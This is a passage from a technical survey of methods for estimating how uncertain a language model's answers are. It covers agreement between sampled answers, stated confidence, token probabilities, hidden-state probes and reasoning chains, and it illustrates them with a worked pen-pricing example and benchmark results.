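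EigV estimates the number of meanings. Let W be the table of similarities and D a table with each answer's total similarity on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The measure uses the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalized Laplacian, L:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers fall into separate groups, EigV equals the number of groups, which is two in the pen example. If the entailment model instead gives £6 and £8 a similarity of 0.2, EigV falls to 1.5, so the two answers count as somewhere between one meaning and two.

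Eccentricity (Ecc) uses the eigenvectors of the same Laplacian to give each answer a position in space. An answer far from the average position gets a low confidence score, and the question gets a high uncertainty score if the answers are widely scattered.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, the choice between these three measures mattered less than the choice of how to measure similarity. One alternative, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It takes little compute, but it ignores word order and can rate two answers as similar when they differ only by a "not". Another alternative counts two answers as similar unless they contradict each other. This failed on a question about why the plague in Athens was so devastating. The model's answers included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle", which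 don't contradict each other, so the uncertainty score was low. Entailment gave a high score because none of the answers follows from another.

With entailment, the measures worked well on LLaMA's answers to TriviaQA. Keeping only the half of the questions with the lowest Deg uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. But the measures didn't always beat semantic entropy, whose weighted version did slightly better on the same questions with LLaMA 2.

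### Longer answers

Two biographies of the same person rarely entail each other, even if both are accurate, because they mention different facts. SelfCheckGPT deals with this by checking one sentence at a time. As Wang and Zhang describe it, the method samples several more responses and uses an entailment model to estimate how likely each one is to contradict the sentence. It then averages these probabilities to get the sentence's uncertainty score.

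Suppose a biography includes the sentence "She was born in 1961". Two of four further samples also give 1961, one gives 1964 and one doesn't mention a date. The contradiction probabilities might be 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.50, for an average score of 0.38. The 0.50 arises because the method drops the entailment model's "neutral" category, so a response that leaves out the date has to count as some mixture of support and contradiction. A sentence about a minor detail may therefore get a high score only because the other samples omit it.

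Farquhar and colleagues avoid that problem by turning each claim into questions. A model might produce "In what year was she born?" from "She was born in 1961". They then sample three new answers to each question, add the original claim, and average the semantic entropy over the questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it takes many more requests than SelfCheckGPT, which reuses the same few samples for every sentence.

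### Rewording the question

Another way to get varied answers is to paraphrase the question. If a model answers £6 to "What do twelve pens cost after a 25% discount?" but £8 to a paraphrase, its answer depends on wording that shouldn't matter. SPUQ, one method of this kind, weights each paraphrase by its similarity to the original question. If two paraphrases have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and only the first produces the original answer, the confidence score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

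*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of estimating uncertainty from the agreement among five GPT-3.5 responses to each question, using five datasets. Resampling the same question had an average AUROC of 0.730, paraphrasing it had 0.692, and adding misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be ..." had 0.696.

Paraphrasing fell furthest behind resampling on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.744 against 0.927 for resampling. This is probably because small changes to a maths problem can change its answer. Anyone using paraphrases should check that the correct answer hasn't changed, but this is hard to automate for questions that the model finds difficult.

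### Asking the model for its confidence

Verbalized confidence needs only one response, so it takes much less compute than sampling. Xiong and colleagues ran an early large test of it on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, using eight datasets that covered arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. The basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

Most of the scores were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. The scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best average AUROC, at 0.627, and GPT-3 had 0.513, barely better than guessing. GPT-4's average calibration error was 0.18 and GPT-3's was 0.52.

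They also tried several other prompts:

- Reason step by step before giving an answer and a confidence score.
- Judge the answer in a separate conversation, as if someone else had written it.
- State a confidence for each step of the reasoning and multiply them.
- Give several possible answers, with a probability for each.

No prompt was best in every case, and some apparent improvements were misleading. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the questions right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its calibration error was only 0.064 because its accuracy had risen close to its stated confidence, but since every answer got the same score, the scores couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

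Agreement between responses was more useful than stated confidence. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, while agreement between five responses had 0.927. The gap was much smaller on other tasks. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598 and agreement had 0.608.

Later prompts make the model divide its confidence between competing answers. The verbalized probability distribution (VPD), introduced in 2025, asks for several candidates and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 1. For the pens, a model might give £6 a probability of 0.65, £8 a probability of 0.25 and "none of the above" 0.10. A model that lists £8 as a serious possibility can't also give £6 a probability of 0.95.

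Wang and Zhang's 2026 benchmark included these prompts and used four newer models and three sets of open-ended questions. Stating a single number after step-by-step reasoning gave an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for VPD. VPD also reduced average calibration error from 0.23 to 0.14. Turning phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers gave an AUROC of 0.70.

These figures are better than those from 2023, but the questions were different, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the models. Models can still be overconfident. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, Qwen3-4B answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, and when it stated its confidence as a single number, the calibration error was 0.64. VPD reduced that error to 0.20.

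Asking five times and averaging the stated confidence for each group of equivalent answers raised AUROC further, to 0.81 for the single number and 0.83 for VPD. Averaging doesn't always improve calibration. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of CoQA questions correctly, and its single stated number had a calibration error of 0.01. Averaging over five responses increased the error to 0.11, probably because an occasional stray response lowered the score of a correct answer.

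### Combining agreement and stated confidence

Agreement and stated confidence can fail on different questions, so it is useful to combine them. The simplest method weights each response by its stated confidence. If R1 to R4 each have a stated confidence of 90% and R5 has 60%, £6 scores 3.6 / 4.2 = 0.86 instead of the unweighted 0.80.

Xiong and colleagues tested this weighted vote with GPT-4. Its AUROC was higher than that of plain agreement on five of six datasets, but on GSM8K it was only 0.410, against 0.844 for agreement alone. Both methods averaged 0.669. Adding a poor signal to a good one can therefore make the uncertainty estimate much worse, and this may not show in an average over several datasets.

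Wang and Zhang give the formulas for three more elaborate hybrids. BSDetector asks the model whether its answer is correct, and turns "correct", "not sure" and "incorrect" into 1, 0.5 and 0. It then combines this self-check with agreement:

confidence = 0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-check

If the model rates £6 as "not sure", the score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. If it rates R5's £8 as "correct", that answer still scores only 0.44, because agreement has more weight than the rating.

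DiNCo, from 2026, adjusts a model's stated confidence in an answer for the confidence it states in rival answers. Suppose a model gives £6 a confidence of 0.9 but gives £8 a confidence of 0.6 when it considers that answer. The two can't both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 to get 0.6. The final score, 0.7, is the average of this 0.6 and the agreement of 0.8. An entailment model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat one another or don't conflict with the answer, so "£8" and "eight pounds" don't count twice.

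SteerConf (2025) asks the same question with prompts that range from very cautious to very confident, on the principle that a reliable confidence score shouldn't depend much on the tone of the request. It multiplies the average stated confidence, a measure of how steady that confidence is, and the share of responses that give the most common answer. The steadiness is 1 / (1 + σ/μ), where μ is the average confidence and σ is the standard deviation. If five prompts produce confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers are £6, then the average is 0.8, the steadiness is 0.85 and the share is 0.8, so the score is 0.54. Because all three factors are at most 1, the scores tend to be low and may need adjusting before anyone reads them as probabilities.

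Wang and Zhang single out DiNCo and SteerConf as the strongest hybrids on open-ended questions. Both require more than a weighted vote does. DiNCo requires rival answers and an entailment model, and SteerConf requires a set of prompts that change the model's tone.

### When agreement misleads

A model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. If all five responses to the pens question had left out the discount, they would all have answered £8, with an agreement of 1 and an entropy of zero. Arana and colleagues found 101 wrong answers in their 520 combinations of prompt and model, and for 40 of those wrong answers, all five samples agreed. No threshold on agreement could have rejected those 40 without rejecting every answer.

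For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A misconception learned from training data won't vary in this way, so more samples don't help. Asking for a stated confidence may not help either, because the same model supplies it. A second model might help. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which comparing answers with those of another model, even a weaker one, added useful information.

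The opposite problem is that answers can vary for reasons unrelated to error. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The entailment model put these in different groups, so the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. Questions with many correct answers cause the same problem even when the grouping is perfect. McCabe and colleagues built a small dataset in which some questions have hundreds of acceptable answers, and a well-informed model should have high entropy on those questions.

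The experiment by Arana and colleagues couldn't have shown a benefit from grouping answers by meaning on structured tasks, although they conclude that there is none. Their version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match, so it's almost the same calculation as the score they compare it with. The result supports using a simple program for numbers and option letters, but it's no evidence either way about free text.

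Training can also remove the variety that these scores depend on. Companies usually train a base model further to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each version answered every question ten times at temperature 1.

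| | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups in ten answers | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Questions with only one group | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Average entropy (nats) | 2.16 | 0.83 |

The experiment grouped answers by shared pairs of adjacent words, so some of the base model's variety is probably just different phrasing. Its entropy is also close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples, and a score that is high for nearly every question isn't informative either. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the base model's entropy would be better at finding mistakes. It does show a practical limit for the trained model, which is the kind people use. More than a quarter of the questions have an entropy of exactly zero under that model, so the score can't rank them against each other.

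The proportion of unanimous answers can be much higher. In Arana and colleagues' tests, all five answers were identical for 81% of the combinations. Before adopting a score, a user can measure this proportion by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred typical questions and counting the questions whose answers all agree. If most do, agreement between answers will catch some mistakes, but the user will need other evidence to decide which of the unanimous answers to trust.

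## Estimating uncertainty from probabilities and hidden states

When all the sampled answers agree, the model's internals may still differ depending on whether the answer is correct or a repeated mistake. Internals also make it possible to score a single response without sampling several. Token probabilities are the easiest internals to get, and the simplest scores use only these.

### Scores from token probabilities

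The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers tend to score low. An answer of twelve tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, scores 0.54. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.80 beats it. Length normalization removes this effect by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The twelve-token answer now scores 0.95. Perplexity, another common score, is 1/C, so it ranks answers the same way once the sign is reversed.

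Normalization can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes "She was born in 1961", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first four tokens and 0.30 for the year. The product is 0.29, but the normalized score is 0.78 because the four high probabilities raise the average. Some methods therefore raise each token's probability to a weight and multiply the results. MARS, one of the methods that Ou and colleagues describe, sets the weights by how much each token contributes to the meaning. If the year had all the weight, the score would be 0.30.

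Mean token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model didn't choose. With p(v) as the probability of token v at step t, it is

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

To approximate entropy over the full vocabulary, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues collected the top 200 tokens at each step from open-weight models, which covered about 99% of the probability (*How Language Models Fail*, 2026). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only the top 20, which made average entropy less reliable. The margin between the two most probable tokens needs only their probabilities, so the limit doesn't affect it. If "8" has a probability of 0.55 and "6" has 0.30, the margin is 0.25 however the remaining probability is distributed.

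### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) takes a second request, in which the model judges its own answer. One version compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. If the provider returns only the chosen token and its probability, "no" could have a probability from 0 to 0.40, so the score could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1. Lin and colleagues note that a user could instead ask many times and count the replies, which would make P(True) a compute-intensive black-box method.

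Ou and colleagues object that P(True) adds the model's uncertainty as a judge to its uncertainty about the answer. P(True) did badly when Lin and colleagues tested it on older models. They rejected the most uncertain questions first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over all rejection rates. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, this average was 65% with P(True), 61% with random rejection and 79% with semantic entropy. For OPT, P(True) was worse than random rejection on all three datasets.

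### Reasoning makes the answer look certain

Earlier examples gave the "8" in R5 an invented probability of 0.55. A real model could easily give it 0.90, because hardly any other answer fits after R5's earlier text, "Four groups of three; £8". The "6" in R1 might get 0.95. The wrong answer, 8, would then look almost as certain as the right one, 6, because each probability mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the preceding text.

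Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, set out what a user would want instead. The confidence in answer y to question x should take in every chain of thought r that the model could have written:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(y | r, x) × P(r | x)

Suppose that only three lines of reasoning are possible for the pens.

| Line of reasoning | Chance of it | Chance of £6 after it | Chance of £8 after it |
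|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, with discount | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Price per pen, with discount | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Groups of three, no discount | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The sum gives probabilities of 0.77 for £6 and 0.19 for £8. R5 showed 0.90 for £8 because its reasoning had already settled on the third line.

Real chains of reasoning can differ at every token, so the full sum can't be computed in practice, but sampling can estimate it. The model produces each chain about as often as its probability implies, so the share of responses that answer £8 will approach 0.19 as the number of samples grows. Counting answers therefore estimates an answer's total probability across chains, which the token probabilities of a single response don't provide, and it requires only the text of the responses.

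Sampling several answers doesn't help if the method never compares them. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, for example, averages −log p over the sampled answers. If each £6 has probability 0.95 and the £8 has probability 0.90, the five pens responses score 0.062 nats, counting only the answer tokens. Five answers of £6 would score 0.051, so the wrong answer adds only 0.011 nats. The counting version of semantic entropy is 0.50 nats with the wrong answer included and zero when all five answers are £6.

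Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect of reasoning in models that answer questions about images. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and compared it with a version trained to reason. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is how much rejecting the least confident answers first reduces errors compared with rejecting at random, divided by the same figure for a perfect ranking. Random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. They computed the agreement scores from ten samples per question.

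| Dataset | Score | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual maths) | Answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | Answer probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Answer probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
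| | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | Answer probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Without reasoning, the answer's probability ranked answers better than agreement did on all four datasets, and required one response instead of ten. With reasoning, agreement did better. On MathVista, prompted reasoning raised accuracy from about 64% to 70% but halved the rejection ratio of the answer's probability. Welch and colleagues call agreement robust, which fits three of the datasets, but on the pet photographs agreement's score also fell by half or more. A longer description of a photo may not help to identify the breed, and accuracy on this dataset also fell slightly.

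The self-check, a version of P(True), gave mixed results. Prompted reasoning raised its rejection ratio on MathVista from 0.473 to 0.557 but lowered it on the pet photographs from 0.709 to 0.314. The ratio was lower on all four datasets for the model trained to reason than for the model that didn't reason.

To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA responses whose reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked those mentions, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the answer's appearance in the reasoning inflates its probability. The result is less clear on MathVista, where random masking made the ranking much worse, probably because it removed steps needed for the calculation.

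Li, Qiang and colleagues tried to estimate the sum over chains without sampling several responses. Their method, UQAC, uses attention to trace the answer back to the tokens that most influenced it, then traces those tokens back to earlier ones until it reaches the question. It keeps up to ten of these tokens and replaces them, one at a time, with alternatives that had a probability above 0.01. This produces about seven versions of the chain on average, whose probabilities it adds up. On MATH, a set of competition problems, UQAC had a calibration error of 0.26, compared with 0.44 for the answer's own probability, but its AUROC was slightly lower (0.70 against 0.74).

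The improvement in calibration may have little to do with the probabilities. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens that UQAC selects but replaced their probabilities with a single constant. The score then depended only on the number of tokens, and calibration generally improved.

Both papers calculate calibration error on test sets rebalanced so that half the answers are wrong, which can make a score look more overconfident than it is at the model's real accuracy. Gemma 3 27B answered 89% of one set of MATH problems correctly. Its average token probability had a calibration error of 0.445 on the balanced set, which implies a typical score of about 0.945. That is badly overconfident when half the answers are wrong, but only about five points above the model's real accuracy. Anyone who wants a calibrated score should measure calibration at the accuracy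 the system will have in use.

### Following uncertainty along the chain

The final answer's probability is misleading because the reasoning before it has already determined the answer, so several groups have looked for uncertainty earlier in the chain. In the pens responses, that uncertainty might appear where R5 moves to its answer instead of the discount.

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, calculate three quantities at every token of a chain:

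- The entropy of the next-token distribution.
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This is largest when p is 0.5.
- The squared size of the gradient of p with respect to the model's weights. A large value means that a small change in the weights would change p a lot, which the authors use as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

They also calculate each quantity for the eventual answer instead of the next token, which gives six series for each chain. They summarize each series by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the chain, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, then uses these 30 features to predict whether the answer is correct.

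The study tested five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 for Qwen 3 to 0.807 for Qwen 2.5. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 reached 0.799, but Qwen 2.5 scored 0.519 and Llama 3.2 scored 0.550, little better than guessing. The headline figure therefore applies to one model on GSM8K. Uncertainty was generally higher in reasoning chains that led to wrong answers, and it fell less as those chains went on.

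The features from the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, so a system might be able to stop a bad chain before generating all of it. Three hundred tokens could be most of a short solution, however, and stopping early would save more computation if the result held for chains of several thousand tokens. Only the next-token series can be used this way, because the others require the finished answer.

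In one example, Qwen 3 had to work out how much more likely one outcome of rolling a die is than another. It correctly calculated the two probabilities as 50% and 25%, and considered both their difference and their ratio. It then chose the ratio and answered 200%, when the expected answer was 25%. At that choice, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the largest peaks were at the start of the chain and at the "Final Answer" heading, probably because of formatting, so a simple alarm based on the highest peak would not have located the error.

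Thoria and colleagues tested how much of the chain is worth using by comparing a classifier trained on the full chain with classifiers trained on only the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. In failures they call "committed", the model settles on a wrong approach early, and including later tokens makes the prediction worse. In "persistent" failures, the prediction keeps improving as more of the chain is included.

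They report that 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset behaved as predicted, but 14 of those 20 fit by construction, which weakens the evidence. These are the combinations they label committed, meaning that an early part of the chain beats the full chain. Of the nine persistent cases, six fit. Among the committed cases, stopping early improved their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of only 0.013. The results still support testing a few cut-off points instead of assuming that the full chain is best.

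DeepConf, by Fu and colleagues, combines these signals with sampling. According to Grünefeld and colleagues, it uses the model's internal confidence to filter out low-quality chains during or after generation. In the pens example, the model's confidence might dip in R5 where the discount should have been. Dropping R5 would raise the share for £6 from 4/5 to 4/4. But confidence might be lower at the steps in R3 and R4 that round the price of a pen to 67p. If the filter dropped those two chains instead, the share would fall to 2/3. Shares calculated after filtering therefore aren't comparable with plain agreement and need their own threshold.

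### Classifiers trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds an offset b and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

C = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If h is the hidden state at the end of an answer, C is a confidence score for that answer. If h comes from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, C describes the question instead. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces the hidden state anyway.

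The expensive part is the training data. To train a probe to predict correctness, the user has to:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer each one and save a hidden state from the same layer and position each time.
3. Mark every answer as right or wrong.
4. Fit w and b on some of the questions and test the probe on the others.

A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters to fit, one weight per number plus a bias. With fewer training examples than that, it can usually match the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Its performance on the training questions is then meaningless, and the fitting needs a penalty on large weights. The number of mistakes in the training set matters as much as the number of questions. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers, which gives the probe few mistakes to learn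 from.

Other methods that use a model's internals can also need labels. CSL, which weights tokens by attention, doesn't train a probe, but Li, Qiang and colleagues point out that it needs about 1,000 validation examples from the same kind of task to choose which parts of the attention to use.

A probe can instead learn to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. Training requires calculating semantic entropy for each question, but not marking answers as correct or incorrect. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the language model. However, when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is low, so the probe learns to predict low uncertainty in these cases.

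A probe trained on one subject may not work on another. If the training set mixes easy history questions with hard chemistry questions, the probe could score well just by detecting chemistry, and it would then be useless within either subject. A random split between training and test questions won't reveal this, because both sets contain the same mixture. A better test leaves a whole subject out of training and measures the AUROC on that subject alone. Training a new probe on labels from the new subject may not solve the problem either. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every model and dataset, and the classifiers for Qwen 2.5 still scored 0.807 on maths but 0.519 on logic. Their inputs were uncertainty measurements, not raw hidden states, but the result suggests that an internal signal that is useful on one task may not exist on another.

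Hidden states can also be used without training. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, sample k responses and take the final-layer hidden state at the end of each, scaled to length 1. They then calculate

V = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (α/k) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Φ is the matrix of hidden states, and the first term measures the volume they span. For two responses, ignoring the small constant ε, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their hidden states. The determinant is 0.10 for two similar responses with c = 0.95 and 0.75 for two dissimilar ones with c = 0.5. The second term averages the doubt about each response, where pᵢ is the response's probability. The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale.

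For long responses, pᵢ needs length normalization. The five responses to the pens question had made-up probabilities between 0.01 and 0.04, so their average doubt is 0.976. Without normalization, a harder question would score almost the same.

UMPIRE had an average AUROC of 0.818 across eight sets of questions about images, audio and video. EigenScore, which uses hidden states but no probabilities, had 0.807, and semantic entropy had 0.787. Hidden states helped here, but they improved AUROC over semantic entropy by only about 0.02 to 0.03.

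### Scoring a closed model's text with an open model

An open-weight model can score a closed model's text without generating any text itself. At each position, it takes the question and the closed model's text up to that point and computes probabilities for the next token. The user can record these probabilities and the open-weight model's hidden states.

The simplest use of this has the same weakness as before. An open model that reads R5 will probably also give "8" a high probability, because the preceding text leads there. Li, Liu and colleagues avoid relying on one model's probability by comparing two models at every position. They measure the difference between the two next-token distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where H is entropy:

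JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and one bit when they have no tokens in common. Divergent token confidence (DTC) is calculated from the number of positions where the divergence exceeds a threshold, which was set using 100 problems for each family of models. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each of these positions, down to a minimum of 0.05, so a chain with three divergent tokens scores 0.68.

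When the target model's own distributions are available, one method compares the model with a smaller one from the same family. Its AUROC averaged 0.753 over four sets of maths problems, slightly above the 0.727 to 0.738 of standard scores based on the full chain. A version that also uses the average token probability reached 0.808.

They then treated DeepSeek-V3.2 as a closed model and used two small Qwen 2.5 models to score its text. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, DeepSeek's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.408 and an AUROC of 0.855. Using the count of divergent tokens instead reduced the calibration error to 0.135 but also lowered the AUROC to 0.671. Two small models can apparently find signs of difficulty in a stronger model's work, but their score separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones much less well than its own stated confidence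 did.

Li, Liu and colleagues got better results by combining the stated confidence with the number of divergent tokens, m. They raised the confidence to the power m + 4, so a stated confidence of 0.95 with three divergent tokens becomes 0.95⁷, or 0.70. On the same problems, this cut the calibration error to 0.063 and left the AUROC at 0.858. These errors also come from balanced test sets, so a model that is usually right might need a smaller correction. The method also requires the full chain of thought, so it can't be used with the current leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, which hide their reasoning.

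Lau and colleagues used LLaVA, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to score GPT-4o's answers about images. Their method ranked the answers better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did on three datasets. To measure the effect of using a substitute model, they also scored LLaVA's answers with various other models. The AUROC was between 0.840 and 0.875 with a substitute and 0.876 with LLaVA itself. Calibration worsened more when the two models differed a lot, though a small set of labelled examples mostly corrected it.

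The substitute mainly measures how much the closed model's sampled responses differ, much as a separate entailment model does. Those differences are already visible in the text, so measuring them does not imply that the substitute reproduces the closed model's internals. This interpretation fits the finding that the hidden-state term was stable across substitutes while the probability term was not.

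### Comparing levels of access on the same data

Ou and colleagues write that white-box methods can give more precise estimates because they use richer signals. In their tests of 21 methods, though, Deg and EigV performed best overall, and both use only text. The tests covered five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, on trivia, school maths and programming.

Lin and colleagues had found something similar with older models. They compared EigV with the probability-weighted version of semantic entropy for three models on three datasets. EigV did better in seven of the nine cases, and the other two were close. For LLaMA on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the average accuracy after rejection was 40.4% with EigV and 36.0% with semantic entropy.

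EigV ignores token probabilities, but it also differs from semantic entropy by using degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups. Its advantage may come from the similarity measure, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the value of access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues' comparison of weighted and counted semantic entropy is closer to a direct test because the two versions differ only in whether they use the probabilities. They performed about equally well.

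Li, Qiang and colleagues compared methods across a wider range of model access on reasoning problems. The results are AUROCs averaged over nine open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. BBH is a mixed set of logic, maths and common-sense tasks.

| Score | Access | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| Agreement between five answers | Black-box | 0.664 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
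| Probability of the answer, given its reasoning | Grey-box | 0.607 | 0.739 | 0.661 |
| Probability of the whole response | Grey-box | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
| UQAC | White-box | 0.613 | 0.695 | 0.667 |

More access to the model didn't produce a better ranking, but it did make single responses more useful. On the two maths sets, the probability of one whole response worked as well as agreement between five answers. The reason is that wrong responses to these problems were usually longer, as Li, Qiang and colleagues found, and a longer response tends to have a lower probability because it has more probabilities to multiply together. On BBH, where lengths were more even, the advantage disappeared. A user who receives the full reasoning could get part of the same signal by counting its words.

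Scoring a single response seems most useful when the model doesn't reason first. In Welch and colleagues' tests, the probability of one direct answer ranked answers better than agreement between ten, so a grey-box score may work better and take less compute for short factual questions. Gradients seem to add less than probabilities do. Grünefeld and colleagues got an AUROC of up to 0.78 from entropy or p(1 − p) alone, compared with 0.807 from all their features. The gradient measure on its own did slightly worse than either entropy or p(1 − p).

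For models that do reason, internals may be most useful as a supplement to sampling. Thoria and colleagues tested three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with 15 responses to each question. They measured how well each uncertainty score picked out failures, using the area under the precision–recall curve. On this measure, random guessing scores the same as the model's failure rate. Agreement among the responses scored about 0.78, and token-level uncertainty from one response scored about 0.42. Combining the two scored 0.026 to 0.045 higher than agreement alone. The combination helped for all three models, but with so few questions the individual gains could be due to chance.

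The same signals can also identify questions that don't need repeated sampling. For Gemma 4 31B, Thoria and colleagues could skip the extra samples on the 30% of questions with the most confident single responses and still catch nearly all the failures. For the two Qwen models, they could do this on about 20% of questions. At 15 responses per question, skipping the extra samples on 30% of questions would reduce the total number of responses by more than a quarter. This is only possible if the model's provider returns token probabilities.

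## Why explanations can stand in for internal states, and where they fall short

A user who can't see a model's internals can still read the reasoning it writes. The case for treating that text as a proxy for the internals has four steps:

1. A model samples its explanations from its own probability distribution, so the differences between them carry information about that distribution.
2. The probability of an answer is a sum over the explanations that could lead to it, and sampled responses approximate this sum.
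3. Explanations can differ when answers don't, so they show variation that the answers hide.
4. The text of an explanation reflects the computation behind the answer, so uncertainty in the text matches uncertainty inside the model.

Steps 1 to 3 are mostly mathematics and justify measuring how much explanations vary. Step 4 is a claim about how models work, so it needs to be tested with experiments.

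### Adding up the explanations

The second step uses the sum that gave £6 a probability of 0.77 when the pens question had only three possible lines of reasoning. For a question q, an answer a and possible explanations e, it is

p(a | q) = Σₑ p(a | e, q) p(e | q)

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes self-consistency as a sampling method for estimating the most likely answer under this sum. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method, had already suggested using the samples to estimate uncertainty.

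The answer with the highest total probability can differ from the one given by the most probable single response. Suppose the route that omits the discount has a probability of 0.4 and the two correct routes have 0.3 each. The most probable route ends in £8, but £6 has a total of 0.6. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, object that methods favouring probable whole responses make the two correct routes compete, although both support £6. Their method favours answers that many chains of thought support. It beat whole-response methods on maths and coding problems with Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and came close to a plain majority vote on maths. Those results concern accuracy, but a confidence score is meant to estimate the same total support.

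A user with access to token probabilities can average the probability of £6 after each sampled explanation instead of counting answers. For the five responses to the pens question, this again gives 0.77, compared with 0.80 from counting. The two estimates are close because the answer nearly always follows from the explanation before it. Most of the uncertainty is about which explanation the model will write, and a user can see that in the sampled text.

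### Differences that identical answers hide

Let E be the explanation and A the answer. By a standard rule, the entropy of the two together splits into two parts:

H(E, A) = H(A) + H(E | A)

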